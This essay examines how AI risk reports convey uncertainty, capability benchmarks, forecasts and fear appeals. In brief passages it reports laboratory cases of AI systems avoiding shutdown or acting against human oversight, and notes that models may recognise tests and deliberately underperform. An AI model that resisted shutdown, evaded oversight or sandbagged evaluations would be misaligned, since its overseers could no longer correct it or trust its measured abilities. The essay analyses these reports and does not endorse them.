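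The researchers divided the volunteers into four groups. The first had no guidance, and the second could open the IPCC's table at any time. The other two saw a numerical range beside each term in the sentence. One of these groups saw the IPCC's full range, and the other saw a narrower range within it.

Readers took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. When the sentences contained no numbers, the median reading of "very unlikely" was 33%, although the IPCC means less than 10%. A quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. The table helped only a little. Excluding one term not in the official guidelines, 6% of the ranges given by the group without guidance fell wholly within the IPCC's, compared with 13.5% for the group with the table.

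Putting numbers in the sentence worked better. It cut the share of best estimates outside the IPCC's range from 53% to 41% and lowered the median reading of "very unlikely" to 17%, which was still too high even though these readers had the right range in front of them. Clumsy wording may have added to the confusion. To get enough examples of the negative terms, the researchers had rewritten four sentences, producing phrases such as "unlikely that there has not been". But they found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term.

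A later study suggests that the problem extends beyond one American campus. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a survey with almost 11,000 valid responses in 17 languages. In all 25 samples, people read the IPCC's probability terms as closer to 50% than intended. Printing the numbers beside the words made people's readings more similar across languages, which matters because the IPCC publishes in all six UN languages. FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* reports that 27% of people read the terms as the IPCC meant them, rising to 40% when the numbers were included.

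Budescu argues that the definitions are partly at fault. The IPCC's ranges for "very likely" and "very unlikely" are narrower and more extreme than the ranges people use in daily life. When the researchers set new boundaries based on American participants' answers and tested them on British and Australian participants, about 40% of interpretations were consistent with the new definitions, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. He recommends changing the boundaries, removing the overlaps and always printing a numerical range, which authors could narrow when the evidence allowed. EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* likewise reports that researchers consistently criticise using the words alone.

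Readers tend to interpret likelihood terms as closer to 50% than intended, which would affect AI reports differently from climate reports. The IPCC's main warnings use terms such as "very likely", so this tendency makes readers underestimate the problem. Many catastrophic AI risks would be described as unlikely, so readers would overestimate them. If a panel tried to reassure people by calling a disaster "very unlikely", many might take that to mean a chance of one in three. *Verbal probabilities* notes in a review of earlier research that the severity of an outcome can also change how people read these terms. An AI panel that uses likelihood terms should therefore give the numbers in the same sentence, especially when the outcome is frightening.

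Admitting uncertainty may reduce people's trust less than authors might fear. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested the effect in four experiments and a field experiment on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in all. Participants read short news-style texts on subjects that included climate change and immigration. Some texts gave a figure as if it were exact, while others expressed uncertainty in words or as a numerical range. Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figures and the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the texts used words without a range. People's prior beliefs affected how much they trusted the facts, but not how they reacted to the uncertainty.

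Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) found much the same in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, a survey experiment on COVID-19 statistics with 10,519 people. Giving a numerical range may have slightly lowered trust in the number, but it had no effect on trust in the source. Trust in the source matters more to an international panel, because the panel has to publish again next year.

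*Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (Kerr, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) compared persuasive messages about COVID-19 vaccines and nuclear power with balanced messages that disclosed uncertainties. Readers trusted the balanced messages at least as much as the persuasive ones.

None of these experiments used AI risks, and their participants were members of the public, not ministers or their advisers. The experiments also dealt mostly with statistics that have a natural margin of error. A panel that says "experts disagree about whether this could happen at all" is admitting to greater uncertainty, and nobody has shown that readers would react as calmly to that. Still, the results give authors little reason to hide a range when they have one. They also suggest avoiding a vague "there is some uncertainty", which reduces trust without telling readers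 how much uncertainty there is.

### What the AI reports use instead

Neither AI report has a table of defined terms. In the February report, Bengio and colleagues write that AI will "likely" automate a wide range of cognitive tasks, and the reader has to guess whether that means 60% or 95%. They also write that by 2030 progress could plausibly slow down, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. All three may well be plausible, but that doesn't help readers judge which is more likely. The report partly makes up for this with scenarios and expert forecasts.

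The authors show how sure they are mainly through recurring headings. Each section on a risk has a passage on "evidence gaps" and another on challenges for policymakers. They also tell readers what kind of evidence they have. For example, harms from AI-generated media have robust empirical support, while the case for some future risks depends on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. They mark references from AI companies with an asterisk, which lets readers see how much of a passage depends on company research, though it does not correct for bias in that research. Tucker and colleagues could not find a comparable way to check this in the UN Panel's report.

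The February report is strongest where it explains why experts disagree. Some economists expect new jobs to replace those AI takes over, and others expect employment and wages to fall a long way. Bengio and colleagues trace part of this dispute to different assumptions about whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people. Readers could not have learned that from a label such as "low agreement", and governments can use it to watch whether AI is moving in that direction.

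The Preliminary Report lists seven evidence gaps near the end, including labour markets, the environment, the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons, and whether existing governance measures work. The list omits loss of control, although the report elsewhere describes keeping AI agents controllable as an unsolved problem. The Panel calls the entries "example areas", so it is not claiming to be confident about everything else, but a reader who used the list to find out where the science is weak would get the wrong impression. The February report, by contrast, states that there is not enough evidence to determine whether today's capabilities would grow into a loss-of-control risk.

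Without shared terms, the Panel also expresses different levels of confidence in different chapters. It first writes that there are documented cases of elections being "heavily influenced" by deepfakes. In a later box about elections, it writes that some experts link recent cases to AI-enabled interference while others contest this, and that the examples "may point to a recurring pattern". Journalists who accurately quoted different passages could therefore report different stories. If the Panel had had to choose a confidence level in each chapter, the editors would probably have noticed the mismatch.

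The Panel's comparison of AI's effects on jobs in the US and Denmark could also fairly have been labelled "limited evidence". The Panel cites a relative fall of about 15% in the employment of US workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, and near-zero effects in Denmark. It treats the contrast as evidence that institutions shape the technology's effects. That may be true, but the Panel gives no age range for the Danish figure, so the two results may not be comparable. Bengio and colleagues cite research that found no overall effect on employment in either country, with the decline concentrated among early-career workers in exposed jobs. The Panel itself says, in its list of gaps, that current research allows no clear conclusion about the shape of labour-market effects.

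The Panel conveys uncertainty better with numbers. It reports that forecasts of AI's economic effects differ by a factor of ten, and cites a large survey of economists, AI researchers and professional forecasters. Their median forecast for annual US productivity growth was about 1.2% by 2030, rising to nearly 2% if AI advances rapidly. According to a footnote, most of the disagreement was within each scenario, where respondents who assumed the same technology still disagreed about how labour markets would absorb it.

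This does not fit easily with what Bengio told reporters at the launch. According to the United Nations transcript, he said that economists typically reach different conclusions because they have "a different mental picture of where AI will go". Perhaps both are right, since the survey looked only as far as 2030 and disagreement about the technology may matter more over a longer period. The difference matters to a finance ministry, which should follow tests of what AI can do if economists mainly disagree about the technology, but spend its money on hiring and wage data if they mainly disagree about labour markets.

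### Is a consensus report the floor?

Even well-chosen labels don't show what kind of agreement a shared text reflects. If Ressa was right to call the Preliminary Report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", readers should assume that the real danger is at least as great as the Panel suggests.

Part of her reasoning was that the most contested findings need the most evidence. But in the United Nations transcript she describes the text both as built "toward the center" and as "the minimum we all agree on", which are different things. If members settled on a middle position, some of them are less worried than the text suggests, and for them it is closer to a maximum. If the text were the minimum, every member would accept all of it, which the Panel does not require.

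Climate science offers a serious argument for Ressa's side. In *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argued that scientists tend to understate alarming results because their profession values restraint, scepticism and moderation, which leads them to demand stronger evidence for dramatic findings. They pointed to aspects of climate change that scientists, particularly in IPCC assessments, had predicted too cautiously. Herrando-Pérez (2019) argues that the IPCC's openness about uncertainty also makes its reporting conservative.

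These pressures probably affect AI panels too. Scientists will look foolish if they predict a catastrophe that does not happen, but may escape notice if they leave out an unproven danger. There is also some evidence that experts have been too cautious in predicting AI progress. The Panel notes that AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad much earlier than many experts had predicted. But a system can improve faster than expected without doing more harm than expected, so this only partly supports Ressa's claim.

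Researchers could check the climate argument by comparing old projections with later measurements to see whether the projections were too high or too low. Nobody can yet do that for most severe AI risks. The two fields may also have different cultures. Climate scientists spent years defending themselves against accusations of exaggeration, while some leading AI researchers are well known for their warnings. A junior member of an AI panel might find it harder to object to such a warning than to add one.

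If, as Tucker and colleagues argue, the Panel has both smoothed over disagreement and given catastrophic risk too much prominence, some of the members whose disagreement was left out could have thought the text too alarming. The critics do not show that this happened, and they had no access to the Panel's discussions. The reporters who heard Ressa's claim also had no access, so they could not check it.

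Bengio and colleagues report that experts disagree about extreme risks. Some consider even human extinction plausible. Others consider such outcomes implausible, either because they think AI will never have the necessary abilities or because they expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. A text that both camps can sign will include wording like "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", as the Panel's summary does. The first camp will find that too weak, and the second can accept it because "may" commits them to very little, though they might have preferred to leave the sentence out.

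The Panel could settle the matter fairly easily by asking its 40 members, anonymously, whether they think each main finding is too strong, too weak or about right, and publishing the totals. If nearly all the dissenters answered "too weak", Ressa would have good grounds for calling the text a floor. The Panel could also use confidence language that shows how strong the evidence is for each competing position, as Tucker and colleagues suggest. Until it publishes the totals, "the centre of our views" would be a safer phrase than "a floor", and Ressa's own explanation supports it.

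### One risk, two sentences

The two reports seem to disagree most about loss of control. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems "lack the capabilities to pose such risks". In July, the Panel wrote that reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous systems "are lacking". Someone who read only one report might either relax or think that people were already losing control, depending on which one they read.

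The sentences are compatible because the first is about what AI systems could do at the time, and the second is about the tools people would have for controlling much more independent ones. A town can truthfully report that its river is too low to flood and that it has no flood defences. Whether it should start building them depends on how fast the water is rising and how long the work will take.

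Each group accepts most of the other's point. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which AI operates outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. They say this would require sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and a setting that gives the system the opportunity. They found early signs of the capabilities, but not at the necessary level. Their view of safeguards is close to the Panel's. They describe aligning AI with human intentions as an open scientific problem and add that managing the risk could take a lot of preparation. The Panel does not claim that any existing system could permanently escape control.

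Some differences in emphasis remain. The Panel's summary mentions the laboratory cases of systems avoiding shutdown but does not add, as the February authors do, that systems showing such behaviour in experiments typically fail in basic ways or get caught. The Panel also describes reliable methods for controlling AI as "lacking" in its summary but "underdeveloped" in its chapter on governance. "Underdeveloped" is better because it conveys that researchers are working on such methods and have made some progress. With "lacking", a hurried editor could delete the word "reliable" and produce a headline saying that there is no way to control AI.

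A single sentence can hold both findings if it gives the setting, the strength of the evidence and the limits:

"In laboratory tests published before December 2025, AI systems sometimes acted against human oversight, though they usually failed or researchers noticed (good evidence). It is unclear how often this would happen in ordinary use (little evidence). Nobody has yet shown a reliable way to control much more autonomous systems."

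A press officer will want to shorten this long sentence. The detail about what usually happened in the tests should go first, because readers can find it in the full report. "In laboratory tests" has to stay, since without it the sentence becomes a claim about products that people use every day. The two ratings also need to stay separate. An overall label of "medium confidence" would hide that researchers know a fair amount about what can happen in a test but very little about what would happen outside one.

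The sentence deliberately gives no probability for loss of control itself. Experts disagree about what future systems will be able to do, how they will behave and where people will use them, so a single figure would wrongly imply that they share an estimate. Bengio and colleagues call loss of control a risk "with uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity", which is accurate but does not show a minister how widely experts disagree. A survey like the one on productivity could show the range of their estimates.

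The date in the sentence matters as much as the ratings. The February report used evidence published before December 2025, so its word "current" describes systems that are now a year old. The later Hugging Face incident began in a test and reached a real company, so "in laboratory tests" no longer covers all the evidence, and an author writing the sentence today would have to change it. The incident does not prove that anyone has permanently lost control of an AI system.

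## Describing AI capabilities without hype

Most warnings about AI depend on a claim about what it can do, and the evidence for that claim is often a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks or questions that researchers give to different AI systems to compare their scores. A score shows only what share of the tasks a particular system completed, with a particular setup, on a particular date, and hype usually starts when someone leaves out some of those details.

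### What a score supports

Bengio and colleagues call AI capabilities "jagged", meaning that systems do well at some hard tasks and fail at others that look easier. In late 2025, leading systems scored over 80% on a graduate-level science test, but they still had trouble counting the objects in a picture, and a pop-up advertisement could stop them from completing a task on a website. In one study, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States and 12% of those about Ethiopia. Readers naturally expect a system that passes a graduate science exam to be able to count, because a person who passes one can.

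The February report also describes an "evaluation gap": test results do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a system will be in practice. Tests tend to overstate usefulness because their tasks are tidier than real work and some models were trained on the answers. In one study, an AI agent wrote code that worked but needed a lot of human effort before it could be used in a real project.

Tests can understate a model's dangerous abilities. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes that models may recognise when they are being tested and could deliberately do worse. Bengio and colleagues add that it is hard to prove that a system cannot do something, since results depend on the examples and prompts testers use. Adding "real-world performance is usually worse" to every result would therefore falsely reassure readers about dangerous abilities.

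Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper for the OECD, cite a comparison in which expert graders judged AI's work against that of professionals on tasks from 44 occupations, ranging from industrial engineers to nurses. The graders rated AI's work as equal or better 47.6% of the time. This is impressive, but every task was digital and precisely specified. The result supports saying that experts rated AI's work at least as highly as a professional's on nearly half of a set of well-specified computer tasks. It does not support a headline such as "AI can do half of all jobs", because jobs also involve working out what needs doing, and nurses spend much of the day away from a computer.

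Tests are needed because users can misjudge how much AI helps them. Hobbs and colleagues cite trials at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company in which AI assistants helped software developers finish tasks 26% faster. In a different trial, experienced developers worked about 20% slower with AI, although they believed it had sped them up.

### From 8% to 45%

At the UN launch in July 2026, Ressa cited one benchmark to support her claim that progress is accelerating. Humanity's Last Exam consists of 2,500 questions that experts wrote to be too hard for AI. According to the UN transcript, she said top scores had risen from 8% to 45% in 16 months. She quoted the Preliminary Report correctly, but listeners would need more context to interpret the figures.

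The exam was designed to contain questions that AI would get wrong, which partly explains the low first score. The best system's score rose from about 200 correct answers to about 1,125. Calling this a more than fivefold improvement is accurate, but the multiple depends heavily on how hard the exam was. The best system still got over half the questions wrong.

Neither Ressa nor the Panel gave a human score for comparison. Specialists would presumably do well in their own subjects and badly in most others, so 45% could be far above any one person's score but still below that of a team of specialists. It would also help to know how much computing power each system used, since Bengio and colleagues report that models do better on maths and science questions when they can use more of it on an answer. The systems could also have memorised some answers, a problem the Panel itself raises about public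 tests.

Two scores also cannot show acceleration, which takes at least three points in time to measure. The Panel has better evidence for Ressa's claim in a later chart. The research group Epoch AI combines about 40 benchmarks into one index, and the best score on it rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 points a year after that. Even so, the Panel says in its summary only that progress is "in some areas accelerating", a more careful claim than Ressa's.

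A fuller sentence would be: "Between early 2025 and spring 2026, the best AI score on a test of 2,500 expert questions written to be hard for AI rose from 8% to 45%." It takes about ten seconds to say, and a listener would know what kind of test it was.

High scores need explaining as well. On GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, the best models now get about 95%, up from 36% in 2023. They have little room left to improve on it, so if scores level off, it will probably be because the test has become too easy. An inattentive reader could conclude that AI has stopped improving.

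### Four months or seven

The Panel's other prominent figure is a doubling time of four to seven months for the length of software tasks that AI can complete. Researchers measure a task's length by the time a human expert would need, not the time the AI takes. If the doubling time is *d* months, the length grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) after *t* months, so small differences in *d* soon lead to large differences in task length.

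| Doubling time | Task length after one year | Task length after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 8 hours | 64 hours |
| 4.6 months | 6.1 hours | 37 hours |
| 6.6 months | 3.5 hours | 12 hours |
| 7 months | 3.3 hours | 11 hours |

After two years, the fast end of the Panel's range implies tasks of eight working days, and the slow end implies tasks of less than a day and a half. Someone who quotes only "every four months" is therefore predicting tasks nearly six times as long as someone who quotes only "every seven months", even though both are quoting the same sentence of the report.

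The two middle rows come from a later chart in the UN Panel's report, which gives a doubling time of 6.6 months for the earlier period and 4.6 months since October 2024. The "four to seven" range appears to come from these two rates. If so, it describes a change of pace, although most readers would think researchers were unsure of a single rate. The midpoint would then be a rate that did not apply in either period. Rounding 4.6 down to 4 also raises the two-year figure from 37 hours to 64. The Panel could have avoided these problems by giving both rates with their dates, so that readers could judge whether the recent pace would last.

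The length of task an AI system can complete also means little without a success rate. In the February report, the best systems succeeded half the time on software tasks of just over two hours, 80% of the time on tasks of about 25 minutes, and less than a quarter of the time on four-hour tasks. The same systems could therefore be described as doing two-hour tasks or half-hour tasks, depending on the success rate chosen.

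The trend does not apply to AI in general either. Hobbs and colleagues list doubling times that range from 2.5 months for science questions to 20 months for self-driving cars. Around the same time, AI could succeed half the time on science questions equivalent to 741 minutes of expert work, but only on ordinary computer tasks equivalent to less than two minutes. Even careful authors make mistakes with such numbers. The paper's text gives 217 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5 on software tasks, while its table gives 137, probably because someone misread 2 hours 17 minutes.

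### Presenting an uncertain future

The Panel writes that "if this rate of improvement continues", AI agents will soon complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks. That condition is essential, but it covers only one possible future. Hobbs and colleagues describe four, each with a different assumption about how the doubling time changes. The lengths below are for software tasks that AI would have a 50% chance of completing in mid-2030.

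| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Assumption | Task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Much like 2025, with a lot of human support | One more doubling, then a plateau | 4 hours |
| Progress slows | A useful assistant for clearly defined tasks | Each doubling takes 30% longer | 2 days |
| Progress continues | Does month-long professional projects under broad direction | Doubling every seven months | 24 days |
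| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at most or all cognitive tasks | Each doubling is 10% faster | Over a month |

The days in this table appear to be 24 hours long, because a month in it equals 43,830 minutes, which includes nights and weekends. Twenty-four such days come to 576 hours, or more than 14 weeks of full-time work. A minister who took them for working days would imagine a project of about five weeks.

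The authors stop at one month because they doubt that the measure is useful beyond it. They also call the 10% in the last scenario "relatively arbitrary". They calculate that AI would reach that scenario in 2027 if each doubling came 30% faster, and in 2034 if each came only 3% faster.

The four scenarios are given no probabilities, on the grounds that the evidence cannot rule any of them out. This is reasonable, but some readers will assume that each has a one-in-four chance, and others will pick one from the middle because it looks moderate. Nobody can check afterwards how accurate the scenarios were either, because almost any outcome would fit one of them.

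Choosing which scenarios to include is a judgement. The UK Government's *AI Scenarios 2030* has five, which also cover effects on society. In the most extreme, "Take-Off", the economy grows substantially, but many people lose their jobs and misaligned systems pose severe risks. One of the report's key findings is that AI capabilities will continue to increase, whereas the OECD authors treat a plateau as plausible.

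Forecasts include probabilities, so people can check them. Bengio and colleagues used a Forecasting Research Institute survey in which experts gave a 50% chance that AI would score 55% on undergraduate-level problems from FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by 2027, and 75% by 2030. In the experts' median scenario, AI would use 7.4% of US electricity by the end of 2030.

In a separate pilot study, two groups estimated the chance that AI research would speed up enough for two years to bring as much progress as the six from 2018 to 2024. AI forecasting experts put it at 20%, and superforecasters, generalists with a good record of prediction, put it at 8%. Both groups thought a dramatic acceleration unlikely but far from negligible, which a minister could not learn from four scenarios.

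The mathematics forecast soon proved too low. By July 2026 the Panel had reported a top FrontierMath score of 88%, so AI had passed the experts' midpoint forecast for 2030 about four years early. The Panel's figure covers three levels of difficulty, some above undergraduate level, so the forecast was, if anything, further off than the scores suggest.

The Panel's own chapter on AI science would have benefited from scenarios. It opens by stating that the field is advancing towards networks of agents and, "ultimately, self-improving systems", as if that outcome were certain. Bengio was more careful with reporters. He said that companies could "hit a wall" next month or that AI could speed up its own development. He was agnostic about which would happen, though he saw no evidence of a plateau.

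### When caution misleads

Authors who try to avoid hype by choosing the lower of two figures, or by listing things that AI cannot do, can also mislead readers, especially once the text is a few months old. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could "reliably complete" some coding tasks that would take a person about half an hour. "Reliably" overstated an 80% success rate, but the half-hour figure was soon far too low. By December, leading systems often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

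The two results come from different tests, so dividing one by the other would be wrong. Still, readers of the February report had good reason to expect its half-hour figure to go out of date. At the report's seven-month doubling time, half an hour would become about an hour and 40 minutes within a year, and at the faster recent rate, about three hours. Any official still planning around half an hour in December would have been relying on a badly outdated figure.

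The same report has a table of tasks that, according to most experts, AI "cannot" perform, such as carrying out projects of several days independently and solving mathematical problems that require new insight. Yet the report also projected that, if the trend continued, AI would complete well-defined software tasks of several days by 2030, which would make part of the list outdated. "Cannot" sounds like a permanent limit of the technology. The evidence supported only "could not, as of December 2025", which will stay true however quickly AI improves.

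Forecasts can also be too cautious. The experts' FrontierMath forecast was too low, and AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad much earlier than many experts had predicted.

These misses are a good reason not to treat the lowest forecast as the safest, but they do not prove that the next forecasts will also be too low. Both concern mathematics, where computers can often check answers and so generate new training material. They do not show that forecasters have underestimated how much harm AI will do or how quickly hospitals will adopt it. According to Bengio and colleagues, medical AI that matches human accuracy in research often needs another three to five years before hospitals use it widely.

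AI's abilities also remained uneven as the scores rose. In July 2026 the UN Panel still listed reliability, physical tasks, complex projects and performance across languages among AI's limitations. Authors therefore have to update each claim separately, because assuming equal progress everywhere would correct old understatements but exaggerate what AI can do in its weaker areas.

### Cut-off dates and updates

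Every assessment has a cut-off date for evidence, usually earlier than the date on its cover. Hobbs and colleagues published in February 2026 using information up to October 2025, and their starting ratings of AI's abilities describe systems from late 2024. Ressa told reporters that the Panel's numbers ran through May, which "already feels like a while ago". The two headings on the Panel's chart of benchmark scores give different end dates, April and May 2026.

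The studies a report cites are even older than the report. Bengio said at the launch that research on AI and jobs typically takes one or two years, during which AI keeps improving. A new report can therefore include both a recent benchmark score and an employment figure that reflects much weaker systems. A reader who compares them may conclude that powerful AI has little effect on jobs.

The simplest remedy is to date the figure in the same sentence and say which way it has probably moved. The Panel does this well in one place, where it reports that AI agents in a test beat human researchers on engineering tasks of up to two hours but did less well on eight-hour tasks. It then adds that systems have improved since and that the results are a minimum.

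For bigger changes, the International AI Safety Report has Key Updates and the UN Panel has thematic briefs. These let authors update one topic without revising the whole text, as the Panel did for loss of control after the Hugging Face incident. In July, the Panel listed topics for future briefs, including the environment, child safety, governance instruments and particular sectors such as space and finance. The list is open-ended, but it does not include a general update on capabilities, the part of the report that goes out of date fastest.

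An update also doesn't help someone who has already downloaded the old report, who needs a notice on the original page listing the figures that have been replaced. *AI Scenarios 2030*, the full version of the UK Government Office for Science's scenarios, includes an annex on updates since an April 2024 report. A short list of this kind, with each old claim beside the new one, would help a busy official more than a second long document. It would also show which earlier judgements had lasted, and so how far to trust the next ones.

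### Evidence from the companies

The Panel warns that safety assurance largely depends on "developer goodwill", because companies design most of the tests and choose which results to share with governments. Yet its box on Mythos, which finds security flaws in software, relies heavily on what Anthropic published. Critics have objected to this reliance, and it does look inconsistent with the Panel's own warning.

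Using company data was better than refusing it, because few outsiders could use Mythos and the panel would otherwise have had very little to say about one of the most important developments of the year. A panel can reasonably use a company's figures while warning about them, provided that readers can tell which figures they are. In the box, readers mostly cannot tell, because only the count of bugs in the Firefox browser has its own reference, which leads to an article by Mozilla, Firefox's maker. The other examples, such as a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system, have no reference of their own.

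Some company claims are much easier to check than others. If a company reports a flaw in public software, the people who maintain that software can confirm it. They cannot confirm how many false alarms the model raised or how much the search cost, and the box mentions neither. Mozilla's evidence is more valuable because it comes from outside Anthropic, but it also needs careful reading. The Panel describes a 1,000% surge in monthly security fixes, from between 20 and 30 to 423. The increase is at least 1,300%, and some of it may reflect extra staff time spent fixing bugs.

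The Panel could have attributed each example in a few words, such as "according to Anthropic" or "Mozilla reports." For test results, readers also need to know whether anyone outside the company repeated the test and whether the company could have withheld a bad result.

Some people who distrust the industry argue that warnings about powerful AI advertise it. They have a point, since a company that calls its model too dangerous to release also tells customers and investors how capable it is. The Panel writes that developers restricted access to such models "reflecting the high stakes of these capabilities", which presents the companies' likely explanation as the Panel's own finding. The developers might also have had commercial reasons, such as high running costs or a wish to serve large customers first.

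A warning can be good for business and still be true. The OpenBSD flaw let an attacker crash a machine remotely, regardless of who profited from the news. There is also little sign that international panels have driven sales. By the Panel's figures, the leading AI companies' annualised revenue grew from about $2 billion in 2023 to more than $70 billion in 2026, and nearly all of that growth came before its report.

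The charge of hype is useful as a test of wording. The Panel warns about "AI washing", meaning false or exaggerated claims about what AI can do, including in layoff announcements. Yet its own introduction says AI can "industrialize cognitive work at scale", which sounds like marketing. Marketing would leave out that a pop-up advertisement can derail an AI agent, or that the agent fails one time in five on half-hour tasks. A warning that includes such failures, with their dates, is more accurate and much less useful for selling AI.

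## Choosing how urgent to sound, and what warnings do to the public

Authors who have accurately described what AI can do must still decide how strongly to urge readers to act. A warning that is too mild may delay action, while one that is too strong may frighten people needlessly or lead them to ignore the next report. Researchers have studied this problem since the 1950s, mostly in health campaigns, and a few have recently run experiments on warnings about AI.

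### When fear leads to action

A fear appeal is a message that describes a danger in order to persuade people to do something about it. In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte published an influential theory of how such messages work, the extended parallel process model.

Suppose a bank warns a customer that criminals can use AI to imitate her son's voice on the phone. According to Witte's model, she judges how serious the threat is and how likely it is to affect her. If it seems trivial or remote, she stops paying attention. If not, she becomes afraid and judges the bank's advice, which is to hang up and ring her son on his usual number. If she believes that ringing him would expose the fraud (response efficacy) and that she could do it in a panic (self-efficacy), she deals with the danger. Otherwise she deals with her fear, by telling herself that it won't happen to her, avoiding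 the subject or deciding that the bank is trying to manipulate her.

Witte and Mike Allen combined the results of more than a hundred articles in *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000), expressing the effects as correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The French version, *Une méta-analyse des appels à la peur* (Allen and Witte, 2004), reports small correlations between stronger fear appeals and attitudes (0.14), intentions (0.11) and behaviour (0.15). The correlation with defensive reactions such as denial was 0.20, so the same messages that led some people to act also made others turn away.

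Fear and efficacy each had a separate effect in the data, and messages that combined strong fear with a workable response did best. Witte's model predicts that fear and efficacy multiply each other's effects, so fear would achieve little without a believable remedy. The data did not show this interaction, but Allen and Witte caution against drawing conclusions from its absence.

Fifteen years later, a larger analysis, *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), covered 127 articles with 27,372 participants. It compared people who saw a fear appeal with people who saw a milder message or none, and measured the difference as *d*, the gap between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals vary). The last column below converts *d* into the chance that a random person from the fear-appeal group would score higher than one from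 the other group, assuming scores follow a bell curve. A message with no effect would give 50%.

| Studies included | *d* | Chance of a higher score |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.29 | 58% |
| Message said the remedy works or that people can carry it out | 0.43 | 62% |
| Message said neither | 0.21 | 56% |
| University students | 0.34 | 59% |
| General public | 0.14 | 54% |

Fear appeals work on average, but their effect is modest. It was about twice as large when the appeal included a statement about the remedy. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no conditions in which fear appeals backfired, even without such a statement, contrary to a common belief among campaigners. But they found no benefit in raising fear from moderate to high (*d* = −0.05). Only 21 samples allowed that comparison, so a modest effect in either direction remains possible. Still, writers who have already made clear that a risk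 is serious have little reason to make the description more frightening.

Most of this research compares a frightening message with a weaker one, so it does not show whether a hopeful message would have done better. *How can we better frame COVID-19 public health messages?* cites a meta-analysis of 93 studies (21,656 participants) in which messages about the benefits of preventing disease were more persuasive than messages about the harm of not preventing it.

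Researchers also measure attitudes more often than actions. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviews 54 articles, only one of which measured behaviour. In that study, Sato and Takasaki showed people a flipchart about tetanus with or without a fear appeal, and the fear appeal made no difference to how many got vaccinated.

Tannenbaum and colleagues looked at people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour towards the danger, but not at whether people would believe the same source next time, which matters to a panel that reports every year.

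### Risks that no individual can reduce

It is doubtful how far the health findings apply to AI warnings, because a frightened smoker can quit, whereas someone who fears that companies will lose control of their AI systems can do little about it alone.

*Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) examined the two kinds of reassurance in Witte's model separately, using 158 comparisons with 19,736 participants. Fear appeals with information that the recommended action works had an effect of 0.35, against 0.18 for those without it. Telling people they were capable of the action made almost no difference (0.29 with, 0.31 without). In 19 comparisons where researchers had varied the reassurance within a single study, fear appeals with reassurance did much better than those that left it out or cast doubt on the remedy (*d* = 0.79).

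This result may not apply to warnings about AI. It suggests that people might need to hear only that a remedy exists, and not that they can apply it themselves, but most of the messages recommended things people could already do, such as using a condom or getting a vaccine. Reassuring people about their ability adds little when they never doubted it, whereas a member of the public who wants to prevent a loss of control over AI has good reason to doubt it. Only one of the 84 manuscripts that Bigsby and Albarracín used varied the two kinds of reassurance independently.

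The effect of a frightening message may also depend on its subject. About 80% of the messages concerned health. The average effect was 0.55 for cancer but 0.06 for environmental and social issues, the category closest to AI. The lower figure comes from only 11 comparisons, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no significant differences between subjects, so it is weak evidence that frightening people about a shared risk has less effect.

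Tannenbaum and colleagues also found that fear appeals worked better for actions people take once, such as getting vaccinated (0.43), than for those they have to repeat, such as exercising (0.21). Political pressure usually has to be repeated, because one letter to a politician seldom changes a law.

For a shared risk, people also have to believe in a longer chain of causes: a letter can influence the government, the government can influence AI companies, and the companies know how to make their systems safer. A panel can supply evidence about the last two links, but the evidence is thin. The UN Panel's list of evidence gaps includes whether existing governance measures work, so the panel cannot honestly offer the kind of assurance that strengthened the health messages. Nobody can yet promise that a rule about testing AI models before release will give good protection, as a doctor can promise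 of a tetanus vaccine.

The health findings apply more directly to AI dangers that people can reduce themselves. Bigsby and Albarracín quote an online security message that told readers they could easily lower the risk of a cyberattack by logging out and using secure passwords. Warnings about cloned voices or children's use of chatbots could likewise pair the danger with a remedy.

Ministers and their advisers are in a different position because they have the power to act. The fear-appeal studies reveal little about them, since about half of the samples in the 2022 analysis included people aged 18 to 22. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes an experiment that randomly assigned AI experts to read one of four texts, ranging from an essay on alignment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell to a news story that avoided existential risk. Researchers could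 similarly give civil servants two versions of an executive summary and ask what they would do next.

### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

Authors also have to decide how urgently to warn about catastrophes that may never happen. Critics argue that these warnings draw attention away from the harm AI already does. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

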